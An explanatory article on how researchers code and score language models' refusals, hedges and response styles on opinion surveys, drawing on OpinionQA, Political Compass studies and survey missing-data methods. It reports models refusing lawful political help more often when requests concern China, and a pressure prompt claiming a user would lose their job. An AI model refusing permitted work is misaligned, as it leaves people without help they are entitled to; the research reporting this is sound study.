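# Coding refusals, hedges and response styles when language models answer opinion surveys

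## How a model and a human group are placed on one opinion scale

Opinion surveys ask a sample of people the same multiple-choice questions, and pollsters report the share who chose each option. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also put these questions to language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). The researchers compare the models' answers with those of human groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, and report which groups a model resembles.

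Any comparison of a model with a human group needs a rule for coding replies that do not fit the answer options, such as a person's skipped question or a model's refusal or "it depends". The rule turns each of these into a number, a separate category or a missing value. People skip few survey questions, so the choice of rule often makes little difference to human results. Some models withhold an answer far more often, so the choice can matter more for them.

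### Items, distributions and positions

An item is one survey question together with its answer options. In July 2021 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 10,221 adults whether they would favour or oppose free tuition at public colleges and universities for all American students. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 92 July 2021 Final Topline* (2021), 34% were strongly in favour, 29% somewhat in favour, 16% somewhat opposed and 20% strongly opposed, while under 1% gave no answer. These shares form the item's opinion distribution. A model's opinion distribution is the probability it assigns to each option.

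A scale position reduces the distribution of answers to one score. If the options are numbered from 1 ("Strongly favor") to 4 ("Strongly oppose"), the average among those who answered in Pew's sample is 2.22, slightly to the favourable side of the scale's centre, 2.5. The average doesn't show how strongly people feel. A group split evenly between the two strong options averages 2.5, and so does a group split evenly between the two mild ones. For this reason, many studies compare whole distributions and not just averages.

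Five behaviours make a model hard to place on such a scale. Take the statement "Public colleges should charge no tuition", with five options from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree":

- A refusal declines to give a view: "As an AI, I don't take positions on political questions." Studies differ on whether an even-handed account of both sides also counts as one.
- A hedge addresses the question but commits to no side: "It depends on how the government would pay for it."
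- Midpoint choice means picking the middle option of the rating scale: "Neither agree nor disagree."
- Acquiescence means agreeing with statements regardless of their content: "Agree", and then "Agree" again when the statement becomes "Students should pay tuition at public colleges."
- Extreme responding means choosing the end points regardless of content: "Strongly agree" here, "Strongly disagree" on the next item, and hardly ever anything in between.

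Acquiescence and extreme responding are response styles, which are tendencies to favor certain answer options whatever the item is about. A single reply is not enough to identify a response style, because someone who agrees with a statement may simply believe it.

### What human surveys record when someone does not answer

Survey researchers call it item nonresponse when a person completes a survey but gives no usable answer to one of its items. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that this is less common on questions with fixed options than on questions people answer in their own words. It was rare on the fixed-option items in Pew's July 2021 survey, where 2 to 3% gave no answer when asked whether churches, colleges and large corporations had a positive or negative effect on the country.

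The meaning of "no answer" depends on the pollster's codes. In the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 184* (2026), code 99 covers both web respondents who leave the item blank and telephone respondents who refuse. Code 98 covers telephone respondents who say "don't know", an option that interviewers do not read aloud. Pew combines the two codes for analysis. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Profile Data Codebook*, from another US survey panel, uses separate codes: 98 for an item skipped on the web, 77 for "don't know" by telephone and 99 for a telephone refusal. A 2% "no answer" share in a Pew table can therefore include people who object to the question, people who know nothing about the subject and people who clicked past it.

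When a questionnaire lists "Not sure" among the options, Pew gives it its own code and counts it as an answer. Listing such an option changes the results a good deal. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* describes an experiment in which only half of a US sample had the option of saying they had never heard of a foreign leader. For Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, the option cut the share with "some confidence" from 34% to 20% and the share with "not too much confidence" from 42% to 25%. The shares at the two ends of the scale barely changed.

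Much the same is true of hedges. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, have historically not offered "It depends" but have recorded it when a respondent volunteered it, and the survey's data files treat it as a valid answer. Web respondents cannot volunteer an answer, so the designers must either show the option or drop it. In *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*, Sparkman, Wells and colleagues (2024) report results for a random part of the web sample that saw the option. When asked whether it is a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children, 62 to 64% of this group chose "It depends". Leaving such options out also has a drawback. In a message that *Estimating public opinion from surveys* reproduces, one respondent wanted an answer given without a "don't know" option to be treated as "forced and therefore invalid".

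### The OpinionQA procedure

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed the procedure that many later studies follow. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice items from 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021 on subjects from guns to privacy. For each item, they computed the opinion distribution of the whole sample and of 60 US demographic groups, using Pew's weights to correct for over- and under-representation in the sample. They then tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to continue internet text, and five were trained further to follow instructions or suit human preferences.

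The nine models are now several generations old and their scores are outdated, but researchers still use the method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) applies the same formula across countries, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses it for Asian public opinion.

In OpinionQA, each prompt gave the question, the options as a lettered list in Pew's order (with "Refused" last) and the word "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token, rather than having it write out a reply. Model providers report these probabilities as logarithms, so the researchers exponentiated them and divided each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

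Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat, answers a question on how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities were −0.6 for "A great deal", −0.8 for "A fair amount", −13.4 for "Not too much" and −14.8 for "Not at all". Exponentiating these gives about 0.549 and 0.449 for the first two options and almost zero for the others. Dividing each by their sum gives the model's opinion distribution, which is 55% "A great deal" and 45% "A fair amount".

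Such distributions have two technical limitations. A model can assign probability to tokens other than the answer letters, and Santurkar and colleagues report only that the letters captured at least 30% of it on average. Dividing by the sum makes a distribution based on a third of the model's probability look as complete as one based on nearly all of it. OpenAI also returned only 100 log probabilities, and AI21 Labs only 10. When a letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it an upper bound on its probability, which can overstate unlikely options. When a model writes answers, researchers can also run the item repeatedly and count the replies, as *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) does to check its log probabilities.

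### Distance, alignment and two coding rules

To compare two distributions, OpinionQA uses the 1-Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as piles of earth standing on the numbered options. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work means the share moved times the number of steps it travels. For options one step apart, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) computes it from cumulative shares:

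$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, and $F_P(k)$ is the share of distribution $P$ that falls on options 1 to $k$.

The Wasserstein distance is used because it accounts for how many steps apart answers are on the scale. Suppose everyone in a group answers "A great deal", while one model puts all its probability on "A fair amount" and another puts all of it on "Not at all". Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the options, is 1 for both models. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model, which is one step from the group, and 3 for the second, which is at the opposite end of the scale.

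Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1, which they call alignment, and average it over the set of items $Q$:

$$A(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Dividing by $N-1$, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, makes scores comparable across items with different numbers of options. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

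If a model puts all its probability on "Somewhat favor" for the free-tuition item, Pew's 34% at "Strongly favor" must move one step to match it, the 16% at "Somewhat oppose" one step and the 20% at "Strongly oppose" two steps. Excluding people who gave no answer, the distance is 0.91 and the alignment is 1 − 0.91/3, or 0.70. A model that put everything on "Strongly oppose" would score 0.41. So a model can pick the option nearest to the public's average and still score well below 1, because the public's answers are spread across all four options while the model's are all on one.

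The formula needs a number for every option, and two kinds of option have no obvious number. Santurkar and colleagues settle them as follows:

- They leave "Refused" out of the opinion distribution, for people and models alike, and compare refusal rates separately. Their reason is that nobody knows where on the scale a refusal belongs.
- When the last option before "Refused" is a hedge, such as "Neither" or "About the same", they place it at the mean of the other options. With "Very good" at 1 and "Very bad" at 2, "Neither good nor bad" becomes 1.5.

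The rule for coding hedges can determine how most answers to a survey item are counted. When Pew Research Center asked in 2021 whether it is good or bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more, 15% said good, 29% said bad and 55% said neither.

Two later studies use both the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones. Because the Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't require assigning numbers to the options, it can also include refusals. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it with "Refused" as an additional category, and also reports a Wasserstein distance similar to OpinionQA's.

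A human group's position on the scale is also uncertain, and more so for smaller groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with narrow demographic profiles from the World Values Survey. The confidence interval was about 0.30 wide for profiles with around ten respondents and under 0.05 for those with more than 300.

### Why a harmless rule can start to matter

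In the appendix to OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues report refusal rates, which their alignment scores leave out. A model's refusal rate is the probability it assigns to the "Refused" letter divided by the total probability it assigns to all the answer letters.

| Respondent | Type | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pew respondents | Human | 1.5% |
| j1-grande | Base model | 21.2% |
| ada | Base model | 17.1% |
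| davinci | Base model | 13.7% |
| j1-jumbo | Base model | 13.2% |
| text-ada-001 | Further training | 16.4% |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Further training | 13.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Further training | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | Further training | 2.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | Further training | 1.8% |

The paper's main text describes all the models' refusal rates as low. That description fits the three text-davinci models but not the other six, whose rates are roughly nine to fourteen times the human rate. The models with further training refused less often than the base models they share a name with, but the difference was small between text-ada-001 and ada and much larger between the three text-davinci models and davinci.

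A model that understood nothing and spread its probability evenly over five letters would show a refusal rate of 20%, and the base models are not far from that, so the high rates are not evidence of reluctance to discuss politics. The human and model figures also come from different situations. Pew's panel members fill in web questionnaires by themselves, as Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* explains, and they skip an item by moving on, so Pew labels the column "No answer" in its tables. The models were shown "Refused" as a lettered option, and the experiments with "don't know" and "It depends" suggest that people would also have chosen it more often if they had seen it.

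The share of refusals limits how much the coding rule can matter, whatever causes them. If a share $r$ of the answers is missing, placing that share anywhere on the scale, instead of leaving it out, changes the alignment score by at most $r$. This maximum is 0.015 at the human refusal rate and 0.21 for j1-grande, whose scores against the five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal, differ by only 0.03. The actual effect will usually be much smaller, because reaching the maximum requires all the remaining probability to be at one end of the scale and every refusal to belong at the other. A change that raises or lowers all five scores together would leave their order intact. But an effect one fifth of j1-grande's maximum would be enough to change which group the model appears to resemble, if it changed one group's score and not another's.

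## What counts as a refusal, a hedge or an answer

OpinionQA could measure refusal as the probability a model assigned to one answer letter because its prompt listed "Refused" as an option. Chat models usually write sentences, so an analyst has to classify each reply as a refusal, a hedge or an answer before scoring it. The refusal rate for the same set of replies can range from a few percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on how the analyst classifies them. The question format also matters because some formats give a model no way to refuse or hedge.

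### What each answer format lets through

Researchers have given survey items to models in four main ways: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, making the model choose a letter, listing a "don't know" option, and letting the model write freely and then classifying the text.

Rescaling the letter probabilities, as OpinionQA does, removes every non-answer that has no letter. Suppose a model gives "A" (agree) a probability of 0.30 and "B" (disagree) 0.10. The remaining 0.60 goes to words that would begin a reply such as "I don't take sides on political questions." Rescaling turns 0.30 and 0.10 into 75% and 25%, so the model appears to lean clearly towards agreement, although its most likely written reply was a refusal.

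A forced-choice prompt adds an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options." Any refusal or hedge then violates that instruction, and the analyst has to discard the reply, try again or record it as invalid.

Listing "don't know" or "unknown" as an option gives non-answers their own letter, but it doesn't distinguish whether the model lacks the information, has no view or avoids the subject. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found a further problem in small models trained to imitate larger ones. Rath mainly tested them on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias in which every item includes an "unknown" option. When science questions offered a similar option, which was never correct, models whose training data included refusals chose it on up to 95% of questions. Without the option, they answered as accurately as the original model. Their choice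 of "unknown" therefore reflected a habit of taking the option and revealed little about what they could answer.

The choice was also unstable in some models. Rath ran the original models twice on the same items, changing only the random sampling. Depending on the model, from under 1% to 27% of the "unknown" answers in one run became stereotyped answers in the other. Rath tested models of at most 3.8 billion parameters on a bias benchmark, so the percentages do not carry over to large models answering opinion surveys. The check might carry over, even though opinion items have no correct answer, because an analyst can add the same "don't know" option to factual questions that the model otherwise gets right and count how often the model chooses it.

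Of the four formats, only free text allows every kind of non-answer. The difficulty is then in classifying the text, whether a person or a program does it.

### Forced choice on the Political Compass Test

Most early studies of models' political views avoided the difficulty of classifying responses by forcing models to choose from fixed options. Many used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "The rich are too highly taxed." It offers four options, from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", with no neutral one. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

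Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, searched the literature up to February 2024 and found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the test's four options. Some of those ten presented this as a way to bring out a model's true leanings, and others as necessary to get a usable answer.

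The review also records what some studies did when a model still gave no valid answer. Rozado (2024) repeated each prompt up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked one at random if it never did. Repeating a prompt hides refusals. If a model declines 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one valid answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023) ran each prompt 20 times and kept the most common valid response, so one valid reply and 19 refusals would have been recorded as an answer.

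In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave all 62 propositions to ten chat models, using a prompt that listed the four options but did not tell the model to choose one. A string-matching program marked a reply as valid if, for example, it mentioned exactly one option, and as invalid if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

Every model produced many invalid replies. The two Mistral models gave the most valid answers, to 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions. The share ranged from 6.5% to 45.2% among the three Llama 2 models. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer, while the other version, both versions of GPT-4 and Zephyr gave none. All 12 earlier studies had tested GPT-3.5.

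Demanding an answer more forcefully worked on some models but not others. Both GPT-3.5 versions gave at least 80.6% valid answers when required to give one, but the GPT-4 versions gave few or none however strong the demand. The Llama 2 models chose an option when simply instructed to, but largely stopped doing so when told that the user would otherwise lose their job. A table of forced answers can therefore leave out the models most likely to decline.

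The forced answers were also sensitive to small changes in wording. The researchers asked two of the models about each proposition in ten nearly identical ways, such as "What is your view" and "What are your thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14.

Finally, the researchers had the same two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and spoken remarks on the propositions. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones in at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the opposite shift on any proposition. The format evidently moves answers in one direction, but the experiment cannot show whether multiple choice inflates agreement or essay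 writing inflates disagreement.

The free-text prompts still asked for a "clear stance", so they were also a kind of forced choice. The GPT-3.5 version that gave a valid answer to only one of 62 unforced multiple-choice questions took a side in 91.3% of the essays it wrote in response to these prompts.

These models are now more than two years old, so their rates of valid answers are a poor guide to current models, but the problem with the method remains. If a model takes a side only when instructed to, the side it takes is better evidence of how it follows that instruction than of what it would tell an ordinary user.

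### Eight ways to produce a closed answer

Forcing looks better when the aim is to predict how people would answer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, gave models descriptions of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answer. They generated 32 million simulated responses with ten openly available models and four surveys of political attitudes from the United States and Germany. They compared eight methods, which fall into three groups:

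- Three methods read token probabilities. One takes the first token the model would write, another does the same with the vocabulary restricted to the answer options, and the third reads the token after a fixed opening, "My answer is".
- Three methods restrict what the model can write. It must produce one valid option, or some reasoning followed by one valid option, or a probability for every option.
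- Two methods let the model write freely, then have the same model classify the text, either as one option or as a set of probabilities.

The restricted methods came closest to the human answers overall. Reading token probabilities, the approach behind OpinionQA, often did worse, partly because it produced more unusable output, especially with models that write out reasoning before they answer. Its predictions also changed more when Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in different ways, such as in reverse order or with letters. They measured consistency with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For the largest models, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write one valid option and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text.

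On the seven Pew items, the differences in how closely the simulated groups matched the human ones were small and did not all favour restricting the response. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.070 with first-token probabilities. Forcing a single option raised it by 0.012, and asking for a probability for every option lowered it by 0.016.

These results show which method came closest to the answers of people who responded, but not which best records a model's refusals. The researchers removed people with missing answers to the questions they simulated. They counted unusable model output as a wrong prediction of the individual's answer, and when they compared groups, they dropped any set-up in which more than 10% of the output was unusable.

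The classification step can hide a non-answer even when the model writes freely, because it can force a choice that the original prompt did not. The classifier was prompted to decide whether the text expresses a preference for "exactly one" of the answer options and, if so, which. That is a good working definition of an answer, since it excludes refusals, both-sides accounts and replies that fit two options equally well. But the only labels available were the survey's own options, with none for "no preference", so an essay that weighs both sides without choosing would still be coded as support for one of them. Two of the 12 studies in the Political Compass review had the same weakness. They let the model write freely, then used a classifier that could output only "agree" or "disagree".

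### Where declining ends and hedging begins

A classifier with a label for non-answers still needs a rule for telling a refusal from a hedge. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 of the invalid replies to their unforced questions, ten from each model. Two of the researchers recorded whether the model said it could not express an opinion and gave each reply one of four labels: arguing for both sides, arguing for one side, refusing to answer, or none of these.

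In 95 of the replies the model said that it could not express an opinion, usually with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Yet only 6 replies received the label "refused". In 63 the model went on to argue both sides and in 22 it argued for one. The number of refusals among these 100 replies depends almost entirely on the definition:

| Definition of a refusal | Refusals among the 100 replies |
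|---|---|
| The researchers' label "refused to answer" | 6 |
| "Refused to answer" or arguments for both sides | 69 |
| Any statement that the model cannot express an opinion | 95 |
| Any reply that does not choose one option | 100 |

The 22 one-sided replies are a problem for the two broadest definitions because these replies contain some evidence of a position, which an analyst who keeps only valid answers would discard.

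The researchers always agreed on whether a reply contained the disclaimer. They disagreed on the four-way label in 18 cases, and in 10 of these only one of them had chosen "refused". There were more disputes over that label than refusals in the final count. The disclaimer is the feature that coders can detect most reliably, but it is a poor guide to whether the model went on to discuss the question.

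*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how changing what counts as a refusal can change a comparison. The paper studies models' political guardrails, the rules and safeguards that determine which requests a model declines. The researchers asked four Chinese-developed models for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece. Versions of each request differed only in the place, which was in China, in a foreign country or fictional. The main measure is how much more often the models refused the Chinese version than the foreign one.

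Under their main coding rule, Liu and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the model openly declines, sends the user to official channels without helping, or answers a different, safer question. They count a reply that gives part of the requested help as compliance, however heavily qualified. For requests in Chinese, the gap under this rule was 18.4 percentage points. It rose to 32.3 points when they counted partial help as non-compliance too.

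The reason is simple arithmetic. No reply is both a refusal and partial help, so the share of non-compliance under the broader rule is the sum of the two shares. The gaps add up in the same way:

$$\underbrace{32.3}_{\text{gap in non-compliance}}=\underbrace{18.4}_{\text{gap in refusals}}+\underbrace{13.9}_{\text{gap in partial help}}$$

Partial help was thus 13.9 points more common when the request concerned China. If it had been equally common for both places, the broader rule would have raised both rates by the same amount and left the gap unchanged. Something close to this happened with another comparison in the study. Requests to organise other people met more refusals than requests merely to express a view, and the broader rule changed that difference only from 29.9 to 26.9 points. In English, only 2.2% of political replies gave partial help, compared with about 22% in Chinese, and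 the broader rule changed neither result.

In opinion surveys, too, counting hedges as refusals will alter a comparison between topics, languages or models if hedges are more common in one than in another. The study's codebook does not transfer to surveys, though, because the study concerns requests for help, not survey items. A balanced briefing on pension reform helps a user who asked for a briefing, but it gives no position in reply to "Do you support the reform?"

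There is also reason to doubt the category on which the change rests. Two AI reviewers sorted 3,436 replies into full help, partial help and refusal. Before their disagreements were resolved, their agreement on refusal against everything else was very high (kappa 0.93), and human coders' labels for a sample of 480 replies closely matched the AI labels. With all three categories, kappa fell to 0.76. In the published counts, the reviewers rarely agreed on partial help. One chose it 30 times and the other 383 times, but they chose it for the same reply only 5 times, when chance alone would have produced about 3 matches. Disagreements over the Chinese-language replies, which produced the 32.3, had not yet been resolved. The direction of the change is plausible, but the replies need human coding before anyone relies on the figure.

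### Errors in extracting the answer

The program that reads a model's reply, called a parser, sometimes records an answer the model didn't give. A parser typically looks for an answer letter in the text. If there is no clear letter, a common fallback is to take the first "A", "B" or "C" anywhere in the text. This rule returns "A" for the reply "As an AI, I don't take positions", so if option A is "Strongly agree", the refusal is recorded as strong agreement.

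Rath found that this fallback would have corrupted up to 91% of the extracted answers for the worst-affected models, nearly always by recording them as "A". The errors are concentrated in the models whose answers depart most from the requested format, so they look like a difference between models. They also look like a response style, because the same option is recorded repeatedly, regardless of the question.

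Rath replaced the rule with a sequence of stricter checks. The parser checks first for a letter standing alone, then for a letter at the start of the reply, then for a letter after a keyword such as "answer", and finally for a passage that matches the content of exactly one option. Rath excluded models for which the parser succeeded less than half the time. For every remaining model, it extracted an answer from at least 82% of replies.

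Matching words instead of letters also produces errors. A rule that treats any reply containing exactly one option as valid would record "Many people would choose Agree, but I have no view" as agreement, even though the reply mentions that option without choosing it.

Replies that a parser cannot read need their own category, because counting a garbled or truncated reply as a refusal overstates how often the model refuses. It is less clear how to code a reply that the provider's filter blocks before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals, which makes sense for a study of what users can obtain from a service. A separate code would be better for a study of the model's own answers, because the filter may be part of the service rather than the model.

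### Five replies to one abortion item

Proposition 22 of the Political Compass Test reads, "Abortion, when the woman's life is not threatened, should always be illegal," and is answered with one of the test's four options. The five replies below are invented. The table shows how each reply is coded under three definitions of refusal: (1) only an explicit decline, (2) a decline or a both-sides account, and (3) any reply that does not match one option.

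| Reply | Explicit decline only | Decline or both-sides account | Anything not matching one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather not give an opinion on abortion." | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Supporters of a ban point to the life of the fetus, and opponents to the woman's right to decide." | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "It depends on the stage of the pregnancy." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal |
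| "I don't have personal opinions, but a total ban goes too far." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| "Disagree." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| **Refusal rate** | **20%** | **40%** | **80%** |

The refusal rate quadruples from the narrowest definition to the broadest, although the replies are the same. A low rate also does not mean that the model answered. Under the narrowest definition, four replies are not refusals, but only two of them clearly take a side, so the analyst still has to decide how to code the both-sides account and "It depends".

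The reply that calls a total ban too much is the hardest to code. A keyword search for "I don't have personal opinions" would code it as a refusal under any of the definitions. The broadest definition excludes it because the reader can't tell whether it means "Disagree" or "Strongly disagree". A classifier that chooses only between agreement, disagreement and neither, like the one Röttger and colleagues used for essays, would probably record disagreement but not how strong it is.

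The item's wording also makes "It depends" ambiguous. If the statement is "Abortion should always be legal", someone who thinks the law should depend on the stage of the pregnancy rejects the word "always", so a literal reader could count this hedge as disagreement. If the statement were "Abortion should be legal", the same reply would indicate neither agreement nor disagreement. Coders therefore need to see the item together with the reply.

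An analyst who gives these replies five separate labels (decline, both-sides account, hedge, side without strength, listed option) can calculate all three refusal rates later by adding categories together. Storing only "refusal" or "answer" preserves just one of those rates, and the others can't be recovered without the original text. The finer labels will produce more disagreement between coders, as they did in the Political Compass and guardrail studies. Each label therefore needs its own agreement figure, because a single kappa for the whole scheme can be acceptable even when agreement on one label is close to chance.

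## Scoring refusals by omission, at the midpoint or with bounds

After labelling a reply as a refusal, an analyst must decide how to score it. Suppose a model receives the same item ten times, takes a position in four replies and refuses in six. On a scale from 0 to 10, the four positions average 8. The model's overall average is 8 if the analyst omits the refusals and 6.2 if each refusal counts as a 5. If each refusal could stand for any score on the scale, the average lies between 3.2 and 9.2.

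### The scoring rules as formulas

Let $r$ be the share of replies that take a position and $m$ the mean of those positions. Let $\mu$ be the mean that the refusals would have had if they had been answers. The mean over all replies is then

$$rm+(1-r)\mu$$

The analyst knows $r$ and $m$ but not $\mu$, and the scoring rules differ in what they substitute for $\mu$. In the table, $c$ is the midpoint of the scale, and $L$ and $U$ are its lowest and highest values.

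| Rule | Value used for $\mu$ | Position | Example ($r$ = 0.4, $m$ = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | $m$ | $m$ | 8 |
| Midpoint scoring | $c$ | $rm+(1-r)c$ | 6.2 |
| Worst-case bounds | $L$, then $U$ | $rm+(1-r)L$ to $rm+(1-r)U$ | 3.2 to 9.2 |
| Separate outcome | None | $m$, reported with the refusal rate $1-r$ | 8, with 60% refused |

The midpoint formula can also be written as $c+r(m-c)$, so the rule multiplies the distance between the answers and the midpoint by $r$. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that refuses nine times out of ten scores within half a point of 5, however extreme its few answers are. If the item has four options, the midpoint lies between the two mild ones, at a position that no respondent could choose.

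The worst-case bounds are $(1-r)(U-L)$ apart. For a given scale, this gap depends only on the refusal rate, so running the item more often does not narrow it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the bounds would be 0.15 points apart at the 1.5% refusal rate of the human respondents in OpinionQA, and 7.6 points apart at a refusal rate of 76%.

Reporting refusal as a separate outcome, as Santurkar and colleagues did in OpinionQA, avoids guessing $\mu$. But comparing the model with a human group on one scale requires a single number, and this method gives two, $m$ and the refusal rate. A reader who takes only $m$ as the model's position is in effect omitting the refusals.

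### When leaving answers out is safe

Omission assumes that the missing answers would have had the same average as the others. Statisticians who work on item nonresponse in human surveys distinguish three situations:

- Answers are missing completely at random when the chance of a missing answer has nothing to do with the respondent or the opinion, as when a web page fails to load for some people. The remaining answers are a random sample, so omission is safe.
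- Answers are missing at random when that chance depends only on characteristics that the survey recorded. If young people skip an item more often, but those who skip it think like other young people, the analyst can correct the average by giving more weight to the young people who answered.
- Answers are missing not at random when the chance depends on the opinion itself, even among people who look alike in everything the survey recorded. Lee and Kanazawa (2000), in *HANDLING “DON'T KNOW” SURVEY RESPONSES*, treated Japanese voters' "don't know" answers about party support in this way.

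People who decline a question often differ from those who answer it. In *Silent Identities*, Krell analysed a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans and scored each person's policy views from most liberal to most conservative. People who were "not sure" whether they owned a gun were 19 to 28 points more conservative than those who gave another answer. Those who were "not sure" about the economy were 8 to 19 points more liberal.

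Such replies generally made up between 2% and 8% of the answers to a question, so dropping them has a limited effect on the average. Even if 8% of respondents differed from the rest by 28 points, leaving them out would shift the average by only 2.2 points. If 76% were missing, the same difference would shift it by 21 points.

Treating answers as missing at random can nevertheless work well. About a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, a survey asked 2,074 people whether they would take part and whether they favoured independence. The plebiscite counted people who stayed at home as "no", so only those who took part and favoured independence counted as "yes". In the survey, 1,439 people said yes to both questions, 196 said no to at least one, and the other 439 answered "don't know" to at least one and "no" to neither. The worst-case bounds on the "yes" share therefore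 run from 69% to 91%. According to *A Multifaceted Sensitivity Analysis of the Slovenian Public Opinion Survey Data*, estimates that treated the "don't know" answers as missing at random were stable and close to the actual result, unlike those from models that treated them as missing not at random.

The Slovenian analysts had a real vote to check against, which most surveys lack. Without one, the survey data can't show which of the three situations applies, because that depends on the missing answers. Naylor and O’loughlin (2021), in *Who are the ‘Don’t Knows’?*, examined "don't know" answers to sensitive questions in ten surveys from conflict-affected parts of the former Soviet Union, and concluded that many common treatments did not fit the reasons answers were missing there.

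### "Don't know" as a cover for an opinion

In 1992 the National Election Study, an academic survey of US voters, asked whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children attend school together. Interviewers first asked whether respondents had been concerned enough about the question to favour one side. This made it easy to decline to answer, and 35.3% gave no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, 49.4% supported government action.

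Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, suspected that some opponents of integration had withheld their opinions because they feared appearing racist. To test this, he used a selection model, which jointly estimates one equation for whether a person gives an opinion and another for what that opinion is. Each equation has an error term for influences the survey did not measure, and the model estimates the correlation between the two error terms, $\rho$ (rho). If $\rho$ is zero, the unmeasured reasons for answering are unrelated to the unmeasured reasons for supporting integration.

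Berinsky estimated $\rho$ at 0.753 (standard error 0.224). Unmeasured influences that led people to answer also led them to support integration, so people who didn't answer were more opposed than similar people who did. Correcting for this lowered estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%.

The corrected figure implies that only about 11% of those who gave no opinion supported government action. Midpoint scoring, which here counts half of them as supporters, would have given 49.6%, almost the same as omission, because the recorded opinions were already split nearly evenly. When $m$ is close to $c$, omission and midpoint scoring give similar results, and both can be far from the truth. The worst-case bounds of 32% and 67% contain the corrected figure, but they are too wide to rule out a clear majority in favour.

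Berinsky checked the method on the 1989 election for mayor of New York, in which David Dinkins, who was black, faced Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. In a poll that ended the day before the vote, 14% were undecided, and Dinkins had 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates. He won with 51.2%. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3% for Dinkins without the correction and 51.8% with it. This is good evidence that the undecided voters leaned towards Giuliani, but we can't tell from one election whether the correction would be as accurate elsewhere.

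"Don't know" can also be an honest answer. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* reports on favourability questions about two recent US presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination. The share of "don't know" answers explained more than 90% of the variation in how confident the other respondents were, on average, in their opinions. This suggests that many people who say "don't know" are near the threshold between having an opinion and having none, and aren't concealing one.

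### What imputation and selection models need

Imputation replaces each missing answer with a prediction based on respondents who answered and are similar in other ways. It requires recorded characteristics that predict the opinion, and it usually assumes that answers are missing at random given those characteristics. Imputation based only on age and education would have missed Berinsky's hidden opponents, because it would have given them the opinions of people of the same age and education who answered.

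A selection model allows answers to be missing not at random, but it requires a variable that affects whether people answer without affecting what they think. Without one, the estimate of $\rho$ depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the error terms. Berinsky used people's political knowledge, how often they discussed politics and how hard they had been to contact for an interview. The contact measures had no detectable effect on whether people answered, so the result depended mainly on knowledge and discussion, which may directly influence opinions about school integration.

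Another danger is that a selection model produces a single estimate that looks as certain as any other, even though it leaves out the uncertainty about why answers are missing. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete contingency tables*, which uses the Slovenian data, points out that choosing one such model sets aside the other possible explanations, so that ordinary sampling error seems to be the only uncertainty left.

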